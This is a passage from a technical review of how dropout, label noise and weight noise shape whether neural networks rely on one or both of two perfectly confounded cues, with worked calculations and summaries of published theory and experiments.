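The dropout objective favours neither cue, so the starting weights and the path of training determine how much the layer uses each. In a layer of linear units, let uⱼ be the weight from colour to unit j and vⱼ the weight from shape. Each training step changes uⱼ and vⱼ in the ratio s₁ to s₂, or leaves both unchanged if dropout removes the unit. The quantity s₂uⱼ − s₁vⱼ therefore keeps its starting value in every unit, whichever units dropout removes.

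If all the incoming weights start close to zero, every unit ends up weighting colour and shape in the ratio s₁ to s₂. The two cues then contribute to the output in the ratio s₁² to s₂², as in the linear model trained without noise.

Dropout can still shift the split between cues through the outgoing weights, because it spreads the output over units that initially responded to different cues. For example, a layer with scales of 1 might have one unit that copies colour, with an outgoing weight of 1, and another that copies shape, with an outgoing weight of 0. The contributions of colour and shape then start at (1, 0). At a drop rate of 0.5, training only the outgoing weights brings the contributions to (0.33, 0.33). Training all the weights in very small steps brings them, by direct calculation, to about (0.57, 0.10), so colour still supplies 85% of the output. Both endpoints minimise the same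 objective, with an expected loss of 1/3.

So a network whose units barely change during training should behave more like the fixed-units case. Fine-tuning a pretrained network, which is sometimes done with a drop rate as high as 90%, can leave the units nearly unchanged.

### Deep linear networks

Theory for deep linear networks leads to a similar conclusion. Mianjy and Arora (2019), in *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, analysed these networks under squared error with dropout on every hidden layer. Many settings of the weights produce the same function, but some have a lower dropout penalty than others. For a network with a single output, they show that the lowest penalty for a given function is ν times its mean squared output on the data, where ν depends only on the drop rate and the number and width of the hidden layers. With one hidden layer of 2n units, ν is λ/(2n), which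 agrees with the calculation above. With three hidden layers of 100 units each and a drop rate of 0.5, it is about 0.03.

The best network then computes the ordinary least-squares function divided by 1 + ν. In the three-layer example, dropout shrinks the output by about 3% and keeps the least-squares balance between the cues. Input dropout, by contrast, changes that balance when the cues are correlated. The theorem requires that no input feature be an exact linear combination of the others, so it covers cues that disagree on at least a few examples. When the cues always agree, neither least squares nor dropout on the hidden units determines how much the network relies on each.

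*On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) describes the optimal weights for a network with one hidden layer. At any global minimum of the dropout objective, the length of a unit's incoming weight vector multiplied by the length of its outgoing one is the same for every unit. Dropout therefore tends to spread influence across many units instead of concentrating it in a few. But ten equal copies of colour satisfy this condition just as well as five copies of each cue. The analysis also assumes that the input features are uncorrelated, so it does not cover confounded cues.

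### Units that align

Hidden-unit dropout can also make units more alike. Zhang and Xu trained networks with 1,000 hidden units to fit a curve through a few points, from starting weights that normally change little during training. Without dropout, the units' incoming weights stayed near their starting values and pointed in many directions. With dropout, they gathered into a few directions, which Zhang and Xu call condensation. When they took a network that already fitted the data and continued training it with dropout, its units gathered too, and the penalty alone had the same effect. Choosing training examples at random did not, even with only two per step. In ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, dropout also reduced the proportion of units with clearly distinct incoming weights.

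They explain this with two units and two training examples. The units' contributions must add up to the target on both examples, and the sum of the squared contributions is lowest when each unit supplies half of each target. Dropout therefore pushes the units towards equal outputs on the training data. Each unit in the example has only two incoming weights, and its outputs on the two examples determine the direction of those weights, so units with equal outputs must also have aligned weights.

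That last step fails when the cues are confounded. A colour unit and a shape unit already have equal outputs on all the training images, so dropout doesn't push their weights to align. Zhang and Xu report a related exception, in which a network trained with dropout on a single data point shows no condensation. For linear units, the images of red triangles and blue squares amount to a single data point, because they all lie at one point or its mirror image.

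Units can also align without dropout. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) describes how units that start with very small weights can settle into a few directions before the loss begins to fall. Aligned units in a trained network are therefore weak evidence that dropout aligned them. Alignment also doesn't show which cue or cues the units use, since they could all respond to colour, or all respond to the same mixture of colour and shape.

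### Redundancy measured inside networks

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) set units in trained networks to zero in random order and recorded how accuracy fell. They expected dropout to protect a network only up to the drop rate used in training. Training with dropout can lead a network to copy information into several units, but it doesn't favor more copies than that drop rate requires. If each piece of information is stored in three units, removing 30% of units at random removes all three copies in about 3% of cases, while removing 70% does so in about 34%.

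To test this, they trained networks with two hidden layers on handwritten digits, with drop rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks learned the true labels and others learned random ones, which they could only memorise. All of them lost little training accuracy as long as the fraction of units removed was below the drop rate used in training. Beyond that point, the networks with random labels soon began to fail, while those with true labels were much more robust, and about equally so at all three drop rates. The predicted limit appeared clearly only in the networks that had memorised their data. With true labels, most of the robustness beyond the drop rate seems to have come from something other than the amount of dropout.

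We can also look for copies by measuring how strongly the units depend on one another. *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation* (Kerby, White and Moon, 2024) uses total correlation, which is the sum of the units' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. It is zero if the units are independent and grows as they share more information. The researchers trained ten pairs of digit classifiers at each of two depths. The two networks in a pair had the same starting weights, but only one used dropout, at a rate of 0.5. The table gives the average total correlation captured by five summary factors, on a group of test images that included many fours and nines.

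| Layer | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, first hidden layer | 31.2 | 27.2 |
| Two-layer network, second hidden layer | 51.9 | 98.1 |
| Three-layer network, first hidden layer | 33.7 | 26.4 |
| Three-layer network, second hidden layer | 40.8 | 95.9 |
| Three-layer network, third hidden layer | 76.1 | 162.4 |

Dropout roughly doubled the information shared between units (their total correlation) in the later layers but slightly reduced it in the first. Kerby and colleagues suggest that the first layer extracts simple local features, such as clusters of pixels, which gain little from copying, and that later layers spread more useful features over many units. If so, dropout mostly copies what the first layer has already extracted, which need not include both cues. If the cues always agree in the data, total correlation cannot be used to distinguish ten copies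 of colour from five copies of colour and five of shape, because the units' activities are identical in both cases.

In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) measured redundancy in much smaller networks, with two hidden layers of ten units. They used tasks where they knew exactly which inputs mattered. In one task, the network had to copy the first of two inputs, and the second was irrelevant. In the other, it had to report whether the two inputs differed, which requires both. Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers on both tasks. On the copying task, it also made the networks discard more information about the irrelevant input.

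Confounded cues fall between these two tasks. Shape is unnecessary once the network uses colour, but it is still relevant because it predicts the answer perfectly by itself. The copying experiment shows that dropout can increase redundancy while reducing the number of inputs a network represents, but it does not show whether a network given two equally predictive cues would make many copies of one or use both.

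### When copies use up capacity

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (December 2025) also found more redundancy but less variety, in somewhat larger networks. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues trained the networks on three parity tasks, each of which was to determine whether four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The hidden layers had 16, 32, 64 or 128 units, and the dropout rates ranged from 0 to 0.9.

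To count the features in a layer, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the layer's activity from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then computed each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity and the entropy of these shares, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. The number of effective features is e^H. Ten equally active features count as ten, while two with shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4, so a feature that is rarely or weakly active adds little.

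As the drop rate rose, the number of effective features fell by up to 50%, and accuracy also fell. The fall was sharpest in narrow networks. Bereska and colleagues propose that dropout forces each feature to occupy several units, which leaves room for fewer features, so the network loses the less essential ones. The effect of width fits this explanation, but they did not test the explanation directly, and they describe the result as preliminary.

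If this explanation is right, hidden-unit dropout could make a narrow network drop a second cue. A copy of colour in every unit protects the network's predictions on training data as well as a mixture of colour and shape does. If shape is also harder to extract and needs its own intermediate units, using it leaves fewer units for copies. This trade-off is weaker in a wide network. The parity tasks do not test this, because the network needs all four bits to solve each task and none can substitute for another. Counting effective features on confounded training data would not show whether this happens either, because the autoencoder cannot separate colour and shape into two features if their units always have the same activity.

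### Adding two cues or requiring both

A network might add the evidence from colour and shape, so that either alone affects the output, or it might respond only when both are present. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2021) shows that dropout affects these cases differently. The second requires an interaction effect, which is a part of the output that depends on several variables jointly and can't be explained by any smaller group of them. An interaction effect survives dropout only if all its variables do, which for k variables and a drop rate of q has probability (1 − q)^k. At a drop rate of 0.5, that is 50% for one variable, 25% for two and about 6% for four. Dropout therefore slows the learning of interactions, and the slowing increases with the number of variables involved.

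One experiment added an extra class and k random features to a set of newsgroup posts. The extra class was correct exactly when all k features were above 0.5. The best drop rate was 0.375 when k was 1, 0.25 when it was 2 and 0.125 when it was 3, so less dropout worked best when the task depended more on an interaction. Weight decay and early stopping did not target interactions specifically, as dropout did.

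For two confounded cues, the difference is easy to calculate under squared error. Let colour be 1 for red and 0 for blue, let shape be 1 for a triangle and 0 for a square, and let the target output be 1 for a red triangle and 0 for a blue square. Colour alone, the average of colour and shape, and their product all give the correct output on every training image. Input dropout at a rate of 0.5 sets each feature to 0 half the time and doubles it otherwise. On a red triangle, the variance of the output is then 1 for colour alone, 0.5 for the average and 3 for the product, which is 4 in the quarter of draws where both features survive and 0 in the rest.

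Input dropout thus favours adding the cues and penalises requiring both even more than relying on one. When the cues disagree, as on a red square, the average gives 0.5, whereas the product gives 0, the same answer as for a blue square.

Hidden-unit dropout also suppresses interactions, but Lengerich and colleagues show that the penalty then depends on how many hidden units interact, which may differ from the number of input cues. A single hidden unit can detect the combination of red and triangle by adding the two inputs, subtracting 1 and outputting zero if the result is negative. The network can then add up the outputs of many copies of this unit. No copy depends on any other, so the penalty is the same as for an equal number of units that copy the colour cue. If one unit instead detects red, another detects triangles and a later layer requires both, dropout between those layers discourages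 the combination. So hidden-unit dropout may favour adding the two cues over detecting their combination, or it may favour neither, depending on where the network combines them.

### Self-repair in language models

Some networks develop redundancy without any dropout. When researchers remove a component of a language model to see what it did, later components sometimes make up for the loss. Wang and colleagues (2022) saw this in GPT-2 Small and suggested that dropout had caused it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same effect in a model with 7 billion parameters that had been trained without any form of dropout.

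They gave the model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport a named person plays. In each run they replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, and measured how much the score of the model's preferred next word fell. When they did this to an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, a later attention layer often contributed more to the score, and other layers that normally lower the score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Dropout is therefore not necessary for this kind of robustness.

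Dropout may still increase robustness to losing a component. McGrath and colleagues did not compare their model with an otherwise identical one trained with dropout. They also conjecture that ordinary training might sometimes disrupt a component, which would act as natural dropout and reward the same robustness.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, the parts that make up an attention layer, from models in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair across model families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

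Part of the effect required no backup component. Language models rescale their internal activity before producing an output. Removing a head usually reduces the size of that activity, so the rescaling amplifies what the other components contribute. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this alone offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Another part came from units that normally cancel some of a head's output and cancel less once the head is gone. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.3, even though the network holds no second copy of the information. A network may therefore withstand the loss of a component even if it has no redundancy and uses only one cue.

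### Removing units on conflicting inputs

None of these experiments trained networks on deliberately confounded cues. Even if they had, removing units while testing on ordinary images would not have shown which cues the networks used, because every image would still contain both. For example, if any five units are removed from the earlier network with ten copies of colour, without rescaling the rest, its output on a red triangle falls from 1 to 0.5. The same happens in the network with five copies of each cue.

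For a red square, the colour network outputs 1 and the mixed network outputs 0 when all units are present. Removing any five units from the colour network lowers its output to 0.5. In the mixed network, removing the five colour units changes the output to −0.5, while removing the five shape units changes it to 0.5. Removing units can therefore help locate the parts of a network that carry each cue, but only on images where the cues disagree.

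## Label noise and weight noise in networks with more than one layer

Label noise and additive weight noise did not change the division between colour and shape in the one-layer linear model, because the output's sensitivity to each weight was the size of the input, which training cannot change. In a network with more layers, weights multiply one another, so the output's sensitivity to each weight depends on other weights. Solutions that fit the training data equally well can then differ in sharpness, and noise can move the network from one such solution to another.

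### How label noise moves a network that already fits its data

Suppose a network outputs exactly 1 for every red triangle and −1 for every blue square. Without noise, the gradient is zero and training stops. With label noise, every step has a small error, and the update changes each weight in proportion to this error and to the output's sensitivity to that weight. These changes average to zero, but their effects do not quite cancel.

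For example, suppose colour and shape are each multiplied by their own pair of weights, and the two weights in each pair stay equal. Each update then changes a weight by a percentage of its current value, and that percentage is proportional to the cue's scale. If colour has a scale of 2 and shape has a scale of 1, the noise might raise or lower the shape weights by 10% and the colour weights by 20%. One increase followed by one decrease would then multiply the shape weights by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 and the colour weights by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96.

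The output is now slightly too small, so the ordinary gradient raises the weights again, and the percentage rise is twice as large for colour as for shape. If colour supplies nearly all the output, the colour weights must rise by about 4% to restore it. The shape weights then rise by about 2%, so they end the cycle about 1% higher. If shape supplies nearly all the output, the shape weights rise by about 1% and the colour weights by about 2%, so the colour weights end the cycle about 2% lower. In both cases the balance moves towards shape, the cue with the smaller scale.

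In a larger network, the weight settings with zero loss are like the floor of a valley. Label noise pushes the weights up the sides, and gradient descent pulls them back. Both effects are strongest in the directions to which the output is most sensitive. For small steps they balance, so the typical displacement is the same in every direction that changes the output. At a given displacement from the floor, the loss is lower where the valley is wider. Gradient descent on the sides therefore moves the weights partly along the valley, towards wider parts, where sharpness is lower.

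Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, start from an earlier proof of this effect, which shows that in the limit of very small steps, label noise moves the weights along the zero-loss set in the direction that lowers the trace of the Hessian fastest. Under their assumptions, this drift takes on the order of 1/(η²σ²) steps, where η is the learning rate and σ² is the variance of the noise, while fitting the data typically takes on the order of 1/η. With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the drift takes a million steps and fitting the data takes a hundred.

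### When small weight noise has a similar effect

The additive weight noise that Orvieto and colleagues studied penalises sharpness more directly, because small noise raises the average loss in proportion to the trace of the Hessian. For a cue of scale s that passes through two weights u and v, noise of variance σ² adds exactly σ²s²(u² + v²) plus a constant to the average loss. Paths through more weights add further terms in σ⁴ and higher powers, so the trace approximates the increase well only if the noise is much smaller than the weights.

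How small the weight noise must be depends on the network. Orvieto and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Adding noise to all the weights at once helped only when the noise was very small. Above a standard deviation of 0.1 it lowered accuracy, and at about that level the trace of the Hessian rose sharply instead of falling. Adding noise layer by layer was more reliable and raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

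The Hessian has two parts. The first comes from the squared sensitivity of the output to the weights. The second comes from the curvature of the output multiplied by the network's remaining errors, so it vanishes once the network fits its data. Analyses of weight noise usually drop the second part, but *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) finds that it matters in modern networks, and that weight noise does harm by penalising it. Small weight noise and label noise can therefore have different effects while a network is still learning, even if they favour the same solutions once it fits the data.

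### A separate path for each cue

The two-cue problem can be solved exactly if colour and shape share no weights. Let each cue pass through its own path of L weights, and let w₁ and w₂ be the products of the weights on the two paths. The output on a red triangle is s₁w₁ + s₂w₂, so the contributions are c₁ = s₁w₁ and c₂ = s₂w₂, as before.

The output's sensitivity to one weight on path j is s_j times the product of the other L − 1 weights on that path. If the weights on a path all have the same size, that size is |w_j|^(1/L), and the squared sensitivity is s_j²|w_j|^(2−2/L). Each path has L such weights. At zero loss, under squared error, the trace of the Hessian is therefore

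2L × (s₁²|w₁|^(2−2/L) + s₂²|w₂|^(2−2/L)).

The output is linear in each single weight, so the curvature part of the Hessian adds nothing to the trace.

The assumption that weights within a path are equal in size fits the drift towards flat solutions, because equal weights have the lowest sharpness for a given product. The squares of two weights of 1 add up to 2, while those of weights of 2 and 0.5, which have the same product, add up to 4.25. With two weights per path, label noise also brings their sizes closer together. If the loss is half the squared error, each update multiplies the difference between their squares by 1 − (ηse)², where e is the error at that step.

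In terms of the contributions c₁ and c₂, cue j adds s_j^(2/L)|c_j|^(2−2/L) to the sum in brackets. Minimising that sum subject to c₁ + c₂ = 1 gives the values in the table.

| Weights per path | Scales 1 and 1: flattest split, colour : shape | Scales 1 and 1: sharpness of equal use relative to one cue | Scales 2 and 1: flattest split, colour : shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all splits tie | 1.00 | all splits tie |
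| 2 | all splits tie | 1.00 | 0 : 100 |
| 3 | 50 : 50 | 0.79 | 20 : 80 |
| 4 | 50 : 50 | 0.71 | 33 : 67 |

For L = 2 the sum is s₁|c₁| + s₂|c₂|. When the scales are equal, every split without a negative contribution has the same sharpness. Label noise also cannot shift such a network towards one cue by chance, because it multiplies the colour and shape weights by the same factor at every step. With scales of 2 and 1, colour alone gives a sum of 2, equal use gives 1.5 and shape alone gives 1, so the flattest solution uses only shape. This agrees with the 10% and 20% example.

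It is also the opposite of the ordinary lasso's solution, which puts the whole output on colour. Sharpness multiplies each term of the lasso penalty by the square of that cue's scale, which more than cancels the larger cue's advantage.

With L = 3 and equal scales, using both cues equally gives a sharpness of 2 × (1/2)^(4/3), or about 0.79, relative to using one cue alone, so label noise favours using both. With scales of 2 for colour and 1 for shape, the flattest split is 20% colour and 80% shape, the reverse of the split that gradient descent from zero weights reaches in the one-layer model. But this split is only about 7% flatter than using shape alone, so label noise only weakly favours using any colour.

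The drift may also take a long time to make the network use a neglected cue. The gradient on each weight contains the other weights on its path as factors, so a path whose weights are all zero never grows. For L = 3, very small weights on a path grow at a rate proportional to the square of their size, so starting with weights ten times smaller makes the early growth take about ten times as long.

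Under the formula for L = 3, solutions are flatter when they use more paths, even if those paths carry the same cue. Suppose colour has two paths, shape has one and all the scales are 1. The flattest solution gives each path a third of the output, so colour supplies two thirds. A solution that splits the output equally between the two colour paths is exactly as flat as one that splits it equally between one colour path and the shape path. Hidden-unit dropout had the same limitation, because copies of one cue reduced its penalty as much as a second cue did.

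### Shared layers remove the preference

In most networks, colour and shape feed into the same hidden units. Consider a fully connected linear network with one hidden layer, in which unit j receives colour through a weight uⱼ and shape through a weight vⱼ, and passes its activity to the output through a weight aⱼ. On a red triangle its activity is zⱼ = s₁uⱼ + s₂vⱼ. With the loss defined as half the squared error, the trace of the Hessian at zero loss is

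(s₁² + s₂²) × Σaⱼ² + Σzⱼ².

The incoming weights affect sharpness only through the activities zⱼ, and moving weight from shape to colour can leave those activities unchanged. Like the penalty from hidden-unit dropout, sharpness therefore does not depend on how the weight is divided between the cues.

This calculation agrees with the formulas in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026), which defines sharpness as the trace of the average Hessian. The paper's general expression for a two-layer linear network reduces to the one above when the network has a single output and the two cues always agree. Its formula for the lowest possible sharpness gives 2√(s₁² + s₂²), whatever split between colour and shape generated the labels.

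Under label noise, as under hidden-unit dropout, s₂uⱼ − s₁vⱼ keeps its starting value in every unit throughout training. The same holds for weight noise that is removed after each gradient is computed, and for any network whose first layer receives colour and shape as two numbers.

So label noise can favour one cue, both cues or neither, depending on the architecture. Image networks probably lie between these cases, because some units specialise in colour or outline while later layers combine them. To use either calculation to predict the effect in such a network, we would need to know how many separate paths each cue has and how large its signal is.

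### Theorems about sparse solutions

Most of the published theorems are about the path network with L = 2, also called a diagonal linear network. Researchers often set the two weights on each path equal, so the model's effective weight on a feature is the square of a trained number.

*Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses this model to compare label noise with Gaussian noise of fixed size. It assumes independent Gaussian inputs with d features, of which only a much smaller number, r, affect the correct answer. The starting weights can be arbitrarily large. Stochastic gradient descent finds the r useful features with probability at least 0.9 if the label noise is strong enough, the learning rate is lowered in three stages and the number of examples is on the order of r². Plain gradient descent from the same large weights can end far from that solution.

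Unlike the weight noise of Orvieto and colleagues, the Gaussian noise in this comparison stays in the weights after each update and accumulates. HaoChen and colleagues prove that when there are at most a third as many examples as features, the weights have no stable long-run distribution under this noise, even if the correct answer is always zero. In this model, label noise changes each weight in proportion to its current size, so it weakens as unnecessary weights shrink, while the Gaussian noise is equally strong everywhere. In VGG19, an image classifier, trained in large batches on photographs in 100 classes, adding label noise improved results by around 15%, compared with around 2% for the best-tuned Gaussian noise.

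Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022), in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, describe the outcome more precisely, and their result doesn't require such strong noise. They analyse a continuous-time version of training with non-negative effective weights. Their lasso multiplies each feature's penalty by the average square of that feature, which gives the s_j²|w_j| of the sharpness formula. Below a certain noise level, the useful weights eventually fluctuate around the solution of this weighted lasso, and the others shrink to zero exponentially fast. Noise above a second, higher level drives every weight to zero. In an experiment with 40 examples and 100 features, 4 of them useful, both full-batch and stochastic gradient descent found the right features with label noise, and neither did without it.

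The theorem assumes that exactly one set of features fits the data and meets a condition on scales and correlations. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues illustrate the condition with two features and one data point, which is the problem of colour and shape. When both features are positive and unequal, only the smaller one meets the condition. When they are equal, neither does, and Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues exclude that case as pathological. Both results match the calculation for L = 2. Because the equal case is excluded, the theorem does not cover perfect confounding with equal scales, where the effect of noise is of most interest.

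A related result seems at first to favour the larger cue. In *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021) prove that the noise from training on random examples makes the network end where noiseless gradient descent would have ended from smaller starting weights. Smaller starting weights bring the solution closer to the ordinary lasso's, which uses colour alone when the scales are 2 and 1. They also show that added label noise strengthens the effect if training still converges.

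Their formula resolves the apparent conflict. It multiplies the starting weight of cue j by exp(−Ks_j²), where K grows with the step size and with the total noise over training, so the larger cue's effective starting weight shrinks much more. Suppose all the weights start at 0.01. By a rough calculation from the formula, the network favours colour, the larger cue, until the noise has reduced the effective starting weights to about 0.001 for shape and 0.000001 for colour, and favours shape after that. A short period of label noise can therefore leave the network relying on the larger cue, even though noise that continues long enough favours the smaller one.

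A sparse solution is a success in these studies because only a few features generate the correct answers. HaoChen and colleagues also use independent inputs, so no two features are confounded. But when colour and shape always agree, they predict the label equally well, and the data give no reason to treat either as irrelevant. A sparse solution then uses one cue because of scale and architecture.

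### When every neuron carries the same feature

Gatmiry and colleagues proved a result for nonlinear networks that sounds closer to hedging, since the solution spreads over all the neurons. Their network sums the outputs of m neurons, each of which applies a smooth nonlinear function φ to a weighted sum of the input. They train the incoming weights and fix the outgoing weights at 1. The full theorem requires φ to have positive first and third derivatives and to satisfy a further condition on its derivatives. The function φ(x) = x³ + νx with a positive ν meets all these conditions. The theorem also requires at least as many input dimensions as training examples, linearly independent examples and a sufficiently small learning rate.

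Under these conditions, label noise brings the network close to the lowest sharpness possible at zero loss, whatever its starting weights. At that minimum, all m neurons have the same weighted sum of inputs on each training example. For example i with label yᵢ, this sum is φ⁻¹(yᵢ/m), where φ is the activation function, so each neuron contributes yᵢ/m to the output.

Two neurons that cube their weighted sums show why. The slope of x³ is 3x², and the sharpness at zero loss is proportional to the sum of the squared slopes, where each neuron contributes 9x⁴. The neurons can produce a total output of 2 with a weighted sum of 1 each, which makes the squared slopes add up to 18. One neuron can also produce that output alone with a weighted sum of 1.26, which gives about 22.7. The ratio is 0.79, the same as for two cues on paths of three weights, because a cube is also a product of three equal factors.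 Here, however, the same arithmetic favours two copies of a single feature.

This redundancy of units does not determine which cues the shared feature contains. The sharpness formula of Gatmiry and colleagues includes only the neurons' weighted sums on the training examples. Suppose each image's colour and shape numbers are equal, but the images differ in enough other ways to satisfy the theorem's conditions. One neuron could have weights of 0.9 on colour and 0.1 on shape, another 0.1 and 0.9, and a third 1 and 0. All three would have the same weighted sum on every training image, and the noise never changes the difference between a neuron's colour weight and its shape weight.

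The neurons do become identical if each one's starting weights are a combination of the training inputs. If the scales are also equal, every neuron then has equal weights on colour and shape. But this equality comes from the starting weights and would also hold without label noise.

In experiments by Gatmiry and colleagues, ten neurons trained on three examples with three input dimensions converged to a single feature, as the theorem predicts. The collapse was only partial in cases beyond the theorem, where the examples outnumbered the dimensions and one feature could not fit them all. With six examples in five dimensions, the network converged to two independent directions, and with 15 examples in ten dimensions, the neurons formed clusters.

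### Sparser firing and large steps

Experiments with classifiers usually replace some labels with random ones instead of adding a small number to them. In *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues (2021) replaced each label with a random one with probability p, making a new draw at every step. The hidden neurons in their networks output zero unless their weighted input is positive, so the researchers could count how many were active on a typical example.

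In one task, a network with 240 hidden neurons had to decide whether a point lay on the surface of a 60-dimensional cube or of a slightly smaller cube inside it. With noise at p = 0.2, about 47 neurons were active on a typical input, compared with 94 without noise, and the test error fell from 49% to 21%. On handwritten digits, p = 0.1 reduced the share of active neurons from 25% to 6% and also lowered the test error. The CIFAR-10 experiment used label smoothing, which gives every class a small target probability and approximates the average effect of random relabelling. The share of active neurons in the layer before the output fell from 46.9% to 27.5%, while accuracy stayed slightly above 92%.

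The slow drift towards flat solutions may not be the main cause. Cornacchia and colleagues prove that when a network misclassifies an example, a small enough update on it shrinks the weights in every layer. Random relabelling makes many examples count as misclassified. They also found sparser firing on the digits when they trained only one layer, although earlier theory suggested that regularisation by label noise needs more than one trained layer.

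Unlike additive label noise under squared error, random relabelling under logistic loss also changes the average objective. With two classes and p = 0.2, the label is wrong 10% of the time, so the average loss for a training image is lowest at a score of ln 9, or about 2.2. Without relabelling, the loss would keep falling as the score grew. At a score of ln 9, the average gradient is zero for both colour and shape. Relabelling therefore does not counteract gradient starvation the way input dropout does, because colour is still present at every step and already provides the best available prediction.

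A network with fewer active neurons doesn't necessarily use fewer cues. One with 6% of its neurons active could use both colour and shape, even if another with 25% active used only colour. Cornacchia and colleagues observed that label noise made neurons respond more specifically to one class of digit, but this doesn't show how many cues each neuron detects. For example, a neuron that fires only for red triangles could detect their colour, their shape or both.

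Ordinary training can produce similar noise. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023) show in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* that training on one random example at a time is equivalent to training on the whole data set with label noise whose variance is proportional to the current loss. The noise normally fades as the network fits its data. But if the steps are large enough, the weights bounce from side to side, the loss stops falling and the noise continues. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture from results for diagonal linear networks that this continuing noise leads deeper networks to learn sparse features.

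They trained a DenseNet, a deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and two harder sets of photographs, and measured the share of distinct, non-zero activations in a layer. Near the output, this share was typically 50–60% with small steps and 10–20% with larger ones. On the photographs sorted into 100 classes, and without the usual refinements to training, the test error was 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones. They say it is unclear whether the sparser features caused the better accuracy.

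Their measure counts two units as one if the units' activities have a correlation of at least 0.95. It has the same limitation as total correlation when the cues are confounded, because it would count a colour unit and a shape unit as one feature.

In the two-cue model, all training images give the same gradient, because a blue square reverses the sign of both the input and the error, and the two reversals cancel in the gradient. Choosing images at random therefore creates no noise, however large the steps are. Added label noise would still have an effect, and real photographs differ in other ways that make random selection noisy.

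### Label noise when both layers learn

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed a fully connected linear network with both layers trained in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*. When its weights start at ordinary size, a very wide network of this kind can fit its data while each neuron's weights barely change, which is called the lazy regime. Label noise makes the outgoing weights oscillate, which gradually shrinks the incoming weights and moves the neurons out of the lazy regime. The neurons then align with the function that generated the answers, and the network converges to that function.

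The proof requires a very wide network, an extremely small learning rate, many examples and independent Gaussian inputs. Zhang and colleagues prove the first phase with label noise but, for simplicity, analyse the second with plain gradient descent. The theorem therefore does not show that label noise itself aligns the neurons.

In their experiments, random relabelling raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by around 1.5 percentage points. The resulting networks also kept more of their accuracy when the researchers deleted a given share of the weights. Without noise, another image network trained on only 64 photographs behaved much as it would in the lazy regime. Adding label noise clearly reduced the size of its first-layer weights.

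When the cues are confounded, the noise cannot shrink every combination of a neuron's incoming weights. With Gaussian inputs it eventually acts on every combination, because those inputs vary in every direction. In the images of red triangles and blue squares, however, colour and shape always change together. If the two cues have equal scales, the noise can shrink the sum of a neuron's colour and shape weights but not the difference between them. A neuron that starts out favouring colour therefore keeps that difference, even if the network leaves the lazy regime.

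### Uneven noise can lead to sharper solutions

Xu and colleagues challenge the more general claim that noise leads to flat solutions. They solved a model of deep linear networks with several outputs, where the amount of label noise can differ between outputs. They use "label noise" to mean both fixed errors in the data and new noise added at each step. They build on earlier work showing that, at small learning rates, stochastic gradient descent selects the solution whose gradients fluctuate least.

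Sharpness is the sum of the outputs' squared sensitivities to the weights. The size of the fluctuations is a similar sum, with each output's term scaled in proportion to the noise in its labels. If the noise is equally strong for all outputs and independent between them, the two sums are proportional, and the solution with the smallest fluctuations is also the flattest. If one output's labels are much noisier, training reduces that output's sensitivity even when this makes other outputs more sensitive and the solution sharper.

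One example is a two-layer network that has to copy two independent inputs of equal size to two outputs. If the labels for both outputs are equally noisy, Xu and colleagues' formula gives a sharpness of 8, the lowest possible. If the standard deviation of the noise is ten times larger on one output than on the other, the selected solution has a sharpness of about 18.7. Making the noise more uneven raises the sharpness without limit, even though solutions with a sharpness of 8 fit the data just as well.

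Xu and colleagues also found that uneven label noise led to sharper solutions in nonlinear networks, including transformers, under both squared error and the usual classification loss. In a linear network, the sharpness stopped rising when they switched to full-batch gradient descent, which suggests that the noise in stochastic training causes the rise. Their theory covers small learning rates and describes only where training ends. They say that very large learning rates might suppress the effect.

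The theorems about diagonal linear networks and those of Gatmiry and colleagues still hold despite this result, because all of those networks have a single output, so the noise cannot be uneven across outputs. The two-cue calculations also hold, and they extend to several outputs if each output has its own paths. Uneven noise then changes how quickly each output approaches its split between the cues, but not the split itself. When outputs share layers, as in most classifiers, sharpness alone no longer reliably predicts which solution label noise selects.

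## Experiments in which networks choose between cues

The calculations so far treated colour and shape as two numbers that a network could read directly. In most real data, one cue takes more computation to extract than the other, and several groups have built tasks that control this difference. Two of these groups tried dropout, and their networks still relied on the easier cue.

### Two tests of dropout

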